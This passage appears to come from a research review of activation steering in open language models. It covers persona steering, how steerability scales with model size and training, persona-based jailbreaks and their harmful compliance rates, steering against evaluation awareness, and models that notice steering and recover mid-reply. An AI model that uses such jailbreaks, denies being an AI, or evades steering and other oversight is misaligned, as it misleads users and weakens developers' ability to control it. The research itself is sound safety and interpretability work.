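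A second judge model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled each reply according to who seemed to be speaking. Replies counted as human if the speaker claimed lived experience or a human name, and as nonhuman if it had a name like "AccountBot" and made no mention of being an AI. Esoteric replies counted as mystical. There were separate labels for ambiguous replies and for nonsense. In all three models, steering away from the assistant made it more common for someone else to answer, but the models differed in who that was:

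| Model | Without steering | Steered away from the assistant | Steered to the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | An AI playing the role | Mostly nonhuman speakers, few humans | Theatrical and mystical |
| Qwen 3 32B | Qwen, an AI model | Most often a human with an invented life | Shifts from human lives toward the mystical |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Often a human character already | Non-assistant speakers most often, split evenly between human and nonhuman | Theatrical and mystical |

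Qwen provides the strongest evidence that character steering still works. Its other invented speakers include Dr. Elara Quinn, a nutritionist with over a decade of experience, and a mentor who was born in a small town in Alabama and went to college in New Mexico. Neither prompt supplied a name or a birthplace. The replies read as coherent short biographies, with details that fit the job.

Llama's results are harder to interpret because it often played a human even without steering. When the unsteered model was told it was a planner and asked its name, it answered that it was Ethan Thompson, a strategic planner with a passion for complex situations. But when asked whether it was a language model or was role-playing, it tended to admit it. A steered Llama in the role of an engineer flatly denied being a language model. Steering mainly removed these admissions, and human characters became rarer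 as mystical ones replaced them.

The judge's rules were lenient. Its instructions were to label any reply with a name like "John Smith" as human, and it saw only the first 512 tokens. A model could therefore count as a success by giving a human name and then answering exactly as the assistant would. All five questions were about identity, so the test doesn't show whether the São Paulo economist had views on trade policy that differed from Qwen's. The researchers scored only single replies, so the test also doesn't show whether the persona would last through a longer conversation.

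The Alex Carter example has a more basic limit, which applies to the whole test. The prompt supplied the role, and the steering only loosened the default identity. The axis contains no information about economics or Brazil, and the vector is the same for the economist, the lawyer and the nutritionist, so it cannot have determined which of them the model became.

One could test whether steering can choose the character by removing the system prompt, adding the vector for a single role (for example, the economist's average minus the assistant's), and checking whether the model responds as an economist. Lu and colleagues had the role vectors to do this, but their steering experiments on chat models used only the axis and, for comparison, the direction of greatest variation among the roles.

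Loosening the default identity is still a real result, because that identity is present even when a chat model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to compare Gemma 3 4B, a small model, in three situations: answering as the assistant, playing an assigned persona such as an English teacher or a dog, and writing a story. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, while characters in the stories lacked it. Four features in an early layer could bring the assistant back, so that the model commented on how it would play the persona instead of speaking as it. Three of them still worked after the model had already replied as the persona. This suggests that a model prompted to be an economist is still partly the assistant, and that steering along the axis removes some of the assistant.

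### One voice at high strength

When Lu and colleagues steered much harder, the characters changed from ordinary economists and planners into fantastical beings. Asked for its name as a planner, Llama described gazing into the whispers of the cosmos and replied that it was called Ka'zion. Gemma, in the role of a judge, described itself as a gavel: "Not flesh and blood, but forged in the fires of the Legal Forge." Qwen kept producing human biographies under stronger steering than the others did, but at the extreme its debugger changed from Alex Carter into C-17, who prays to the god of the code.

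These replies cover different subjects in nearly the same voice. In four of the published Llama examples, the model speaks as a researcher, a planner, a moderator and an engineer, and all four replies mention a tapestry, a symphony and the cosmos. The prompt still affects some details, since the engineer mentions gears and pistons and the researcher mentions a microscope. Anthropic's summary of the study makes the stronger claim that the esoteric style appears "regardless of the prompt".

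At moderate strength, the prompt determines which character speaks. At high strength, the axis has more influence, and steering keeps producing the same character. This is probably because of how the researchers computed the axis. Steering away from the assistant means steering toward the average of several hundred characters, including a ghost, a jester and an editor, and that average doesn't correspond to any actual character. Compared with the assistant, these characters may have little in common except that each is a performance. Anthropic similarly suggests that there is some shared behavior at the extreme of "average role-playing". The trait comparison also supports this explanation, with "enigmatic" and "dramatic" at the far end of the axis.

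The mystical replies are grammatical and loosely respond to the question, unlike the single repeated token that Claude produced under extreme clamping, and the judge had a separate label for nonsense. Similar behavior also appears without steering. Danilov and colleagues found features that separate detached assistant replies from immersed role-play and storytelling, and they call the immersed state "Immersive Simulation Mode". When a user expressed strong emotion, the ordinary assistant sometimes slipped into this state and became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma 3 4B did so at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Both are small models, and the link to the axis is the researchers' interpretation. Still, this suggests that strong steering exaggerates something the networks already do and doesn't only break them.

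Lu and colleagues saw a milder version in their three larger models. They ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked where the models sat on the axis. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature. Activations therefore move along this axis in ordinary use, which makes steering along it less artificial than pushing a single SAE feature far beyond its natural range. Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model in its default persona through activation capping, which cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting the model's performance.

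### Whether the new speaker behaves differently

A new name matters less if the model still behaves exactly like the assistant. Lu and colleagues have some evidence on this from 1,100 jailbreaks that each told the model to be someone likely to comply with a harmful request, such as an eco-extremist. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the jailbreaks, compared with at most 4.5% when they were asked the harmful questions without a persona.

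Steering toward the assistant greatly lowered the share of harmful responses. Llama still answered the question put to the eco-extremist, but now recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering away from the assistant raised the harmful share only slightly, and at high strengths the text got worse. The increase may have been small because the prompts already produced harmful responses most of the time. Either way, these results are better evidence that steering can restore the default character than that it can install another one.

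In an experiment without steering, the researchers gave the models one of the 275 roles in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further a model had moved from the assistant, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon complied more than models playing an angel, although the two roles lie about equally far from the assistant, so distance along the axis does not show which values have replaced the assistant's.

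A character may also not last on its own. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it had returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Across many conversations, the user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well but hardly predicted the change in position since the previous reply. A model steered to play an economist would face the same pull toward the assistant whenever someone asked for practical advice. Constant steering might overcome it, but the study didn't test this.

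### Other results on models of 27 billion parameters and more

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* has the most extensive trait results at this size, covering Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model from Alibaba. In the honesty tests, the system prompt gave the model a job and a past failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and told it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. The researchers then steered the model toward honesty. In a second set of tests, the prompt made the model dismissive of people in distress, and the researchers steered it toward compassion.

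Steering largely overcame the prompt. In Llama, honesty scores reached roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores 71 to 78, depending on the method, with coherence mostly close to 90. The effect also lasted across five turns for honesty and ten for compassion, which is the best evidence so far that a steered disposition can persist in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Plain addition of the vector did this too, but even at its best setting it lowered Llama's results on all three tests of general ability and increased repetition. In the compassion conversations, the text also became less coherent over the ten turns. Two gentler methods change activations only at tokens where they fall on the wrong side of a threshold. These methods mostly preserved the model's abilities, although one reduced some of them when steering Llama toward honesty.

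The honesty vector also affected play in *Among Us*, a social deduction game in which a few impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew to win. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to as much as 95%. This is strong behavioral evidence that steering can change a disposition, because the impostors lost more often even though they were instructed to win.

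All of this pushes the model back toward what its developers trained it to be, which is probably easier than pushing it away. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports weaker control over the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The steering vectors came from Llama 3.3 70B playing characters with known scores on each trait. Steering shifted the model's answers to personality questionnaires and its choice of adjectives, but other context in the prompt could easily override the effect.

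Both studies used the same model, but when the vector and the prompt conflicted, the vector prevailed in one study and the prompt in the other. The direction of steering could explain this, since honesty and compassion are part of the assistant's character and a given level of neuroticism is not. But the studies also differ in how they found their vectors and how carefully they searched for the right layer and strength, so the comparison is only suggestive.

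Steering can also change what Llama 3.3 70B says it is. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that when features related to deception and role-play were suppressed, the model almost always affirmed having subjective experience, in short replies such as "Yes. I am here. Now." When the features were amplified, it usually denied this and described itself as a program. The difference is far too large to be chance (z = 8.06). Feature labels were again a poor guide to effects, since amplifying these features produced the standard AI disclaimer rather than more characters. The published result pools the deception and role-play features, so it isn't clear which of them matter.

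*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in January 2025, covers speaking styles. Goodfire checked its SAE features by steering the models toward behaviors such as "talk like a pirate" and "melancholy". It prompted them with greetings, creative writing tasks and factual questions, and a Claude model graded each reply from 0 to 10. The announcement includes no scores, so it shows mainly that Goodfire considered such steering a sensible test of features in a 70-billion-parameter model. Talking like a pirate is also more a matter of style than of viewpoint.

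The weakest result at this size comes from Wu and Henriksson's school-exam experiments. They steered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b with their seven trait vectors and their opposites as the models answered short questions in science and English. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering toward the traits changed the quality of the answers by an average of 0.172 in Qwen3-4B and only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. None of the changes in Qwen3-32B was statistically significant.

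The experiment measured how good the answers were, not how much of the trait they showed, so the model eight times the size may be less resistant to steering than it appears. It could have answered a question about cell membranes sarcastically and still got the biology right. When the steered models graded answers instead of writing them, four of 14 settings significantly shifted the 32-billion-parameter model's marks, though by at most 0.03. Wu and Henriksson also multiplied the raw vectors by 2.0 in every model without adjusting for the typical length of the residual stream, so the steering may have been weaker in the larger model.

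## The case that larger and newer models are harder to steer

The school-exam experiments left it unclear whether Qwen3-32B was harder to steer or was just steered less strongly. Steering also had less effect on larger models in two other tests, on Llama 2 and Gemma 3, which are the main evidence that the technique may stop working. Size and age could each make steering harder, for different reasons. A model with ten times the parameters usually has more layers after the point where the vector is added, while a model released two years later may have gone through much longer post-training even if it is no larger. Most published comparisons change both size and age at once.

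### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat models toward and away from refusing dangerous requests. Each test question offered a refusing answer and a complying one, and they measured how often the model chose to refuse. For each model, they computed the difference in average activations at every layer, added it at one layer at a time, and recorded the largest change in refusal rate that any layer produced.

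This peak change shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues summarise the trend with a curve, in which x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak change:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

| Size | Calculation | Peak change |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.0529 | 0.21 |
| 13B | 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.0043 | 0.09 |
| 70B | 0.081 + almost nothing | 0.08 |

If y is the change in the share of refusals, as it appears to be, steering shifted the smallest model by about 21 percentage points and the largest by about 8. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. From 13 to 70 billion, the effect fell by only about one more point. The curve levels off at 0.081, so it doesn't predict that steering will stop working. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters would be as steerable as the one with 70 billion.

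There is little reason to trust the formula, because Ali and colleagues fitted three constants to three model sizes. A curve of this kind can pass through almost any three values that drop and then flatten out, so a close fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. The floor of 0.081 is essentially the 70B model's result. For models below about 2.3 billion parameters, the formula gives an impossible change of more than 100 percentage points. Without the formula, the evidence is a drop from 7B to 13B on one behavior.

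Their proposed explanation is that larger models do more computation after the injection, which may "drown out" the vector. The layer counts don't fit this very well. Llama 2 has 32 layers at 7B, 40 at 13B and 80 at 70B, so most of the extra computation comes between 13B and 70B, where the effect hardly changed.

Refusal is also an awkward behavior to test. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering toward it, and Ali and colleagues suspect that safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. When a trait is near its maximum, a model can appear to resist steering, as gpt-oss-20b did with its natural traits. The 70B model may also have been steered relatively weakly, because Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of their steering vectors, not to the length of the residual stream. They suggest trying stronger vectors,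 or steering several layers at once, on larger models.

### The owl test

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes a rougher but more recent test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author had Claude build a steering vector from the sentence "The caracara is a(n) …" by subtracting the activations at the word "hawk" from those at the word "owl". The author then asked each model what type of bird a caracara is (it is a kind of falcon) at a range of steering strengths, and counted how many answers contained the word "owl". The author also tested the models on five simple Python problems at the same strengths.

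A steering strength is usable if it is high enough to produce the wrong answer but low enough to leave the coding mostly intact. The range of usable strengths narrowed as the models grew, and the larger models had none, because they became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. The author repeated the test on the three smaller models with a geography question (Sydney against Canberra) and a planet question (Venus against Mercury), and again found that the range narrowed with size. The planet question was the easiest to steer, which the author found odd.

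One concern is about steering against evaluation awareness, which can be seen as making a model believe something false. If the range in which this steering works keeps narrowing, the method will eventually fail on the models where it matters most. On this view, that could happen soon, partly because Llama 3.3 70B can already recover from steering in the middle of a reply.

The measurements are crude. The coding score is based on five problems, so it moves in steps of 20 points. The vector comes from a single pair of words, and an answer explaining that the caracara is not an owl would count as a success. The bigger problem for this report is that the target was a false fact. In the replies, the author attributes most of the absolute difficulty to this, and suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits spread over more layers. If several layers each supply the answer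 "falcon", they can easily override a vector added at one of them.

The relative difficulty worried the author more, since false facts might be hard to induce at any size. But the caracara is an obscure bird, and a very small model may not know what it is. In that case, steering the small model toward "owl" overrides no existing knowledge, while the same vector in a larger model has to override what the model knows about the bird. The test would then measure how much the models know about birds as well as how steerable they are.

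When a model is steered toward a character, there is no correct answer for later layers to restore, except about the model's own identity. Post-training teaches a chat model its name and maker about as firmly as any fact. Yet the steered Qwen answered a question about itself falsely when it claimed to be born in São Paulo. However, Qwen had an economist prompt that could justify a fictional answer, and Gemma had no such prompt.

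### Whether better vectors restore the effect

Several people replied that the owl test used one of the simplest forms of steering. Activations in a larger model may follow more complicated shapes, so moving them in a straight line could produce activations the network doesn't normally produce. Others suggested using more layers and a wider range of questions.

*Steer Like the LLM* found that the larger of two small models was no harder to steer. It measured how strongly each method could express a trait at a fixed level of coherence. The standard difference of averages scored 46.1 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 49.8 on the 8B model, and the best learned method raised these scores to 91.8 and 99.1. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods on two models and likewise finds that learned interventions tend to have fewer side effects for the same result than vectors computed directly.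 However, none of the steering methods it tested had a better trade-off between results and side effects than a written instruction.

How well steering works also depends on the examples behind the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that in earlier work, the dataset often explained success better than the model did. Its own experiments show that, across model families, vectors work better when the activations for the two sets of examples used to build them are clearly separated. A vector built from one sentence about a caracara keeps that sentence's quirks because there are no other examples to average them out.

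One of the people who replied had developed a different method, *AntiPaSTO* (2026), and had seen no clear limit in Gemma 3 up to 12 billion parameters. The method trains small rotations and rescalings of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, so it isn't strictly activation steering, though it has the same purpose. It is trained on prompts that describe the model as honest or dishonest and tested on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The score rises with changes in the intended direction and falls with reversed or unrelated ones.

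| Model | Default settings | After a search for better settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 38.7 | |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.2 | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.5 | |
| Gemma 3 12B | | 43.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.2 | |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | |
| Qwen3 14B | | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | | 9.4 |

With default settings, steering seems to collapse as models grow from 1 to 4 billion parameters. After a longer search for better settings, the 12B model scored higher than any of the smaller ones. The study concludes that the apparent effect of size probably reflects how much effort went into finding settings for each model. This is plausible, but the scores after a search are the best results from exploratory runs, and scores varied by 5 to 7 points with the random seed. Steering hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B even after a search, and the reason is unknown. Steering also had large side effects, as it changed 47% of the 1B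 model's answers to control questions, and those answers should have stayed the same.

According to the write-up of the owl test, better methods might work, but steering would then be reliable only as long as researchers kept doing the work of finding new ones as models grew. That is a serious objection to using steering as a safety measure. The objection matters less to the question of what a network still represents, because a direction that only a sophisticated method can use is still there.

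### Size with comparable doses

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* by Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) comes closest to a matched test of size. They steered 17 open models, from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, toward concepts such as Paris, Einstein, the piano and freedom. To get the steering direction for each concept, they averaged the model's activations over a few sentences about it and subtracted the average over neutral sentences. They then gave the model neutral openings like "My favourite … is" and measured how much steering favored words for the concept over words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo for Paris. They counted the effect only if steering toward the paired concept reversed it and random directions didn't produce it.

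They first used raw units, with the same layer and strength for every model. Steering seemed to become stronger as Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the opposite of what Ali and colleagues found. But one unit of the raw vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length across models, with no regular relation to model size. Wu and colleagues point out that raw units can produce a false decline as easily as a false rise.

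Next they set the strength to a fixed share of the stream's length but kept one hand-picked layer for all models. The results jumped around and could have passed for a collapse. Finally, they chose the layer and strength separately for each model, using some of the concepts for the choice and the rest for scoring:

| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, one setting for all | Concepts passing, setting chosen per model | Average effect, setting chosen per model |
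|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

The columns aren't exactly comparable because the first used eight concepts and the others used 24. In the final version, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. This shows no clear trend in either direction, but it makes a steep decline over this range unlikely.

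Steering still had a clear effect in all five models tested above 14 billion parameters, including two of 70 and 72 billion. But the effect fell from 13.1 at 14B to 4.9 at 32B in Qwen3, and from 11.0 at 8B to 4.5 at 70B in Llama 3.1. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers because they searched fewer settings in the large models. Their reduced search included the depth that worked best in every smaller Qwen3 model, but it left out the weakest steering strength, which may work best for some models. In Gemma 2, the effect did not fall, measuring 21.0 at 9B and 22.9 at 27B. The Wu results therefore show that steering can still work at 70 billion parameters, though it may weaken with size in some model families.

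These results all come from steering toward topics, and concrete topics were easier than abstract ones. In Qwen3-8B, objects averaged 20.4 and people 17.4, against 7.5 for abstractions like justice. A character's outlook may be more like an abstraction than an object, and so harder to steer toward.

Among very small models, steering seems to improve with size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers the Pythia family. Its developers trained every size on the same data, which makes it unusually good for isolating the effect of size. From 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times, and the number of concepts classed as steerable rose from five to nine out of 23. Perhaps the smallest models don't represent many concepts cleanly enough to steer. This increase and the drop in Llama 2 fit earlier work, cited in *What Can We Actually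 Steer?*, in which effectiveness varied non-linearly with size.

Larger models can also appear harder to steer because of which outcome is measured. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Persona steering affected instruction-following about equally at every size, but it affected reasoning less in the larger models. Someone looking only at the reasoning scores would conclude that larger models resist steering. Qwen3-32B's exam answers are ambiguous in the same way.

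However, interpretability researchers have noticed that internal structure often looks cleaner in larger models, and several recent tools for reading activations give neater results on Claude than on open models of 27 or 70 billion parameters. If this also holds for personas, which is an open question, larger models may offer better-separated directions and so better steering vectors. The pattern is still an informal impression, but it makes results on small models, whether positive or negative, a doubtful guide to large ones.

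### Newer models of the same size

In most of these comparisons, model family matters at least as much as size. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, function vectors, condenses worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that should let the model do the task without examples. With default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of model and task combinations. A search over settings raised this share to 52%.

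Model size did not explain the failures. Task vectors, a related method, were more dependable on larger models and worked decently on all seven with 13 billion parameters or more. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' number of layers, vocabulary, activation functions and other features, and found no pattern that predicted which models would respond.

Their results include one comparison across model generations at nearly constant size, for a method called DoLa. It tries to make a model more truthful by comparing the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. On a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the first Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, but left Llama 2 7B at 29% and Llama 3 8B at 32%. DoLa doesn't add a vector to the residual stream, and the newer models started from higher scores, so this is only an analogy for activation steering, but it shows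 how a technique can depend on a quirk of the model it was developed on.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tests ordinary steering vectors more fairly, applying one protocol to four models of about the same size (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj chose the strongest setting that kept estimated losses on three ability tests within a fixed limit, then checked it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings still met both the behavioral and the ability requirement, and with a limit of three points, 72.7% did. These headline figures pool the four models, so they show that steering works within limits at this size, but not whether it got weaker between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

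A newer model of 70 billion parameters can respond strongly to steering. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) sorted models' replies by how they handled requests that conflicted with their trained values, for example by refusing outright or complying with an objection. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding one direction raised the rate of one kind of reply from 0% to 86%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. Ali and colleagues found an effect of only 8 points in Llama 2 70B, and the newer result shows that this isn't a general limit for models of that size. It doesn't show that newer models are easier to steer, because the two studies used different behaviors, vectors and scoring.

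Steering vectors may also partly carry over between model versions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained to improve reasoning in one model often keep part of their effect in a closely related one. This suggests that further training leaves many directions roughly unchanged. A new release built on the same base model may still contain the old directions, even if getting the full effect requires computing a new vector.

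The claim that newer models are harder to steer toward other characters has not been tested by comparing models of the same size from different generations.

### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

Developers now train many models heavily to reason in a chain of thought. The best evidence on the effects of this training comes from OLMo 3, an open model family with published versions from each training stage. OLMo 3 splits into a chat branch and a reasoning branch after the first stage of post-training, so comparing the two branches keeps the base model fixed.

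*AntiPaSTO* scored 0.0 on the base model and 1.8 after the first stage of training. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered this to 0.6 in the chat branch and 1.2 in the reasoning branch. The finished reasoning model was the most steerable, at 6.4. The study suggests that safety training adds filters against changes of persona, while reasoning training leaves the internal structure more flexible. But these scores are all small next to the 31.2 for Gemma 3 1B, and the differences between them are no larger than the usual variation between random seeds, so they neither support nor rule out the idea that reasoning training makes a model harder to steer.

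Reasoning gives a model more chances to change course before it answers. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b with the "evil" vector from its fine-tuned variant, replies scored about 62 out of 100 on average but varied very widely. In the replies that still refused, the chain of thought began to move toward harmful content, then labeled that content as harmful and returned to the model's safety policy. Similarly, a model steered toward a character might begin reasoning as that character, then generate a reminder that it is an AI assistant and give its final answer as the assistant.

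The same study found that 16 of 19 everyday traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. Both models can reason before they answer, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of reasoning training. Zeng and colleagues say it also can't separate the effects of model family, size and post-training.

The two models also differ in architecture. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. An experimenter can still add a vector to the residual stream in the usual way. But the router's choices also depend on the stream, so steering could change which experts process a token, which might strengthen or disrupt the effect.

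Steering can at least affect mixture-of-experts models. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) adjusts only selected parts of the activations to improve accuracy on tasks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on one commonsense test from 93.4% to 97.8% and on two other tests by one or two points. The gains in Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a mixture of experts, were between 0.6 and 1.8 points. None of these tests involved a persona, and no published study compares character steering in a mixture of experts and an ordinary model of the same generation.

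### A test that would separate the causes

Researchers could run a proper comparison with open models that already exist. Each possible cause needs models that differ in that respect and as little else as possible:

| Possible cause | Models to compare |
|---|---|
| Size | Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B |
| Generation | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 at each of those sizes |
| Reasoning training | The chat and reasoning branches of OLMo 3 |
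| Mixture of experts | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B |

The researchers would compute new vectors for every model from the same roles and questions. They could also test the older model's vector in the newer one. If the old vector fails and the new one works, the old one failed because the direction has moved, not because the newer model is harder to steer.

Researchers comparing models would state steering strength as a share of the residual stream's typical length. They would also search for the best layer in each model, since steering worked best about two-fifths of the way through Llama 2 for refusal and four-fifths of the way through Qwen3 for concepts. As in Raj's protocol, they would choose the settings on one set of characters, limit how much ability the model could lose, and score the result on different characters.

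The system prompt should name no character, so that the choice of character depends only on the vector for a single role. Judges would then score whole conversations of ten or more turns for consistency, and these conversations would include questions unrelated to the role. Steering with a random vector of equal length would show how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the model's activations.

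Each model should also play the same characters from a written instruction, without steering. Larger models are generally better at playing characters, so a score that rises with model size could reflect that skill rather than easier steering. Dividing the steered score by the instructed score would partly correct for this. The instructed test would also identify characters that a model can't play at all, for which a failure under steering is weak evidence that the model is hard to steer.

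If scores fell from 8B to 32B in both generations, size would be the likely cause. A drop from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at every size would instead suggest that training is the cause. Repeating the test with a learned vector would show whether the simple method caused the drop, because if the models really are harder to steer toward other characters, the drop should remain with a better vector.

The test would need many characters. Wu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope as small as 0.3 per doubling, which means roughly 70 to 100 concepts. Lu and colleagues' list of 275 roles is long enough. The compute required is considerable but not prohibitive. A full search over layers and strengths in Qwen3-8B took Zeng and colleagues about ten hours on one GPU per trait, so 100 characters would take around 1,000 GPU-hours for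 that model alone. Larger models and long conversations would add to that.

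## Models that notice steering and recover from it

Llama 3.3 70B sometimes recovers from steering while the steering is still on. It begins writing about whatever the vector pushes it toward, breaks off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!", and returns to the user's question. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. Most of the experiments so far measured how much a vector changed the output, which doesn't capture this recovery. If large models did this routinely, a model steered toward a character would write a few sentences in the new voice and then go back to writing as the assistant.

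Noticing steering and resisting it are different abilities. A model notices steering if it reports or reacts to the steering, and resists if its output stays on the original task or returns to it.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

McKenzie and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 on 38 everyday requests, such as how to organize a closet or solve a quadratic equation. Without steering, the models' answers averaged between 88 and 92 out of 100.

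For each trial, the researchers chose an SAE feature unrelated to the request and added its direction to the residual stream at every token of the reply. They excluded features with abstract labels and the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer to that request. They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 out of 100, because weaker steering leaves little to recover from and stronger steering turns the text into repetition or nonsense.

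A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply into attempts and scored them. It could mark a new attempt only where the reply explicitly started over, for example with "Let me try again." A reply counted as a successful recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

In one trial, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward lists of body positions. In the fuller transcript they published online, the model told the user to stand with their feet together, lean forward and count how many times they felt a "zap". It began describing a sitting position, then stopped, said that these methods were not real, apologized, and explained how to count possible outcomes. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt lost points for a stray reference to Snell's law, which comes from optics, so the steering still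 had some effect.

Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered replies. About half of these restarts improved the answer, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models started over in at most 1.2% of replies and recovered in under 1%. None of the models started over in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. Recovery doesn't depend on SAE features, because steering with vectors made from random Wikipedia article titles gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

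Recovery became much more common when the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, the model started over in 31.7% of replies and recovered in 14.8%. About half of its restarts succeeded, about the same share as without the instruction, so it recovered more often because it tried more often. Llama 3.1 8B also restarted more often after fine-tuning on written examples of self-correction, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed than before.

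### Noticing by reading the text

The model reads its own earlier words before writing the next one, and a paragraph about standing and sitting is an obvious mistake in an answer about probability. The model can therefore restart without detecting anything unusual in its activations.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this by taking the off-topic openings of steered replies and giving them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, while the steered model did so in 2% to 3% of replies to the same requests. The steered model's rate is lower here than its overall 7.4% because the test used only replies with long off-topic openings, which excluded those the model had corrected early. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the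 steered model's.

The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make restarts both rarer and less successful. Something inside the model could still contribute to recovery. The researchers found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers shuffled onto the wrong question. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity left it at about 4%. But these features may only respond to a mismatch between question and answer, which the model can also detect by reading the text. About half of them were also no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text.

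The other control concerns what happens after the restart. The steering is still pushing the model off topic, but the model now has some relevant text to continue from. To see whether this text explains the recovery, the researchers took 447 recoveries and compared them with what the steered model wrote in two other situations:

| What the steered model wrote | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
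| A reply from scratch | 8.7 |
| A continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| Its own text after the restart | 54.5 |

The ready-made passage, which was as long as the model's own correction, raised the score by about 22 points, while the natural recovery scored about 46 points above a reply from scratch. Relevant context therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The model's own correction may be stronger context than a neutral passage because it includes an outright statement that the earlier text was wrong. Starting over may also activate internal mechanisms that counteract the steering.

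Selection could explain part of the remaining half. A reply counted as a recovery only if its later text was better than its earlier text, so the 54.5 average excludes failed attempts. The continuations of the ready-made passage were not filtered this way. A fairer comparison would generate new text after each restart phrase and score all of it, including the failures.

### How much resistance this is

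Fewer than 4% of Llama's steered replies contained a successful explicit recovery. This somewhat understates the model's ability to recover, because not every reply needed to. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, and their scores averaged near 30, so perhaps a third never went wrong. That would put the recovery rate among derailed replies at 5% or 6%.

The figures also leave out silent recovery, in which a reply drifts back to the question without an explicit correction. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge to detect this, but it was unreliable. Its top-rated replies averaged 8.2 out of 10 for recovery, while a human rater's scores for the same replies averaged 3.3. Some of these replies had never left the topic. The true rate of recovery could be well above 3.8%, but nobody has measured it.

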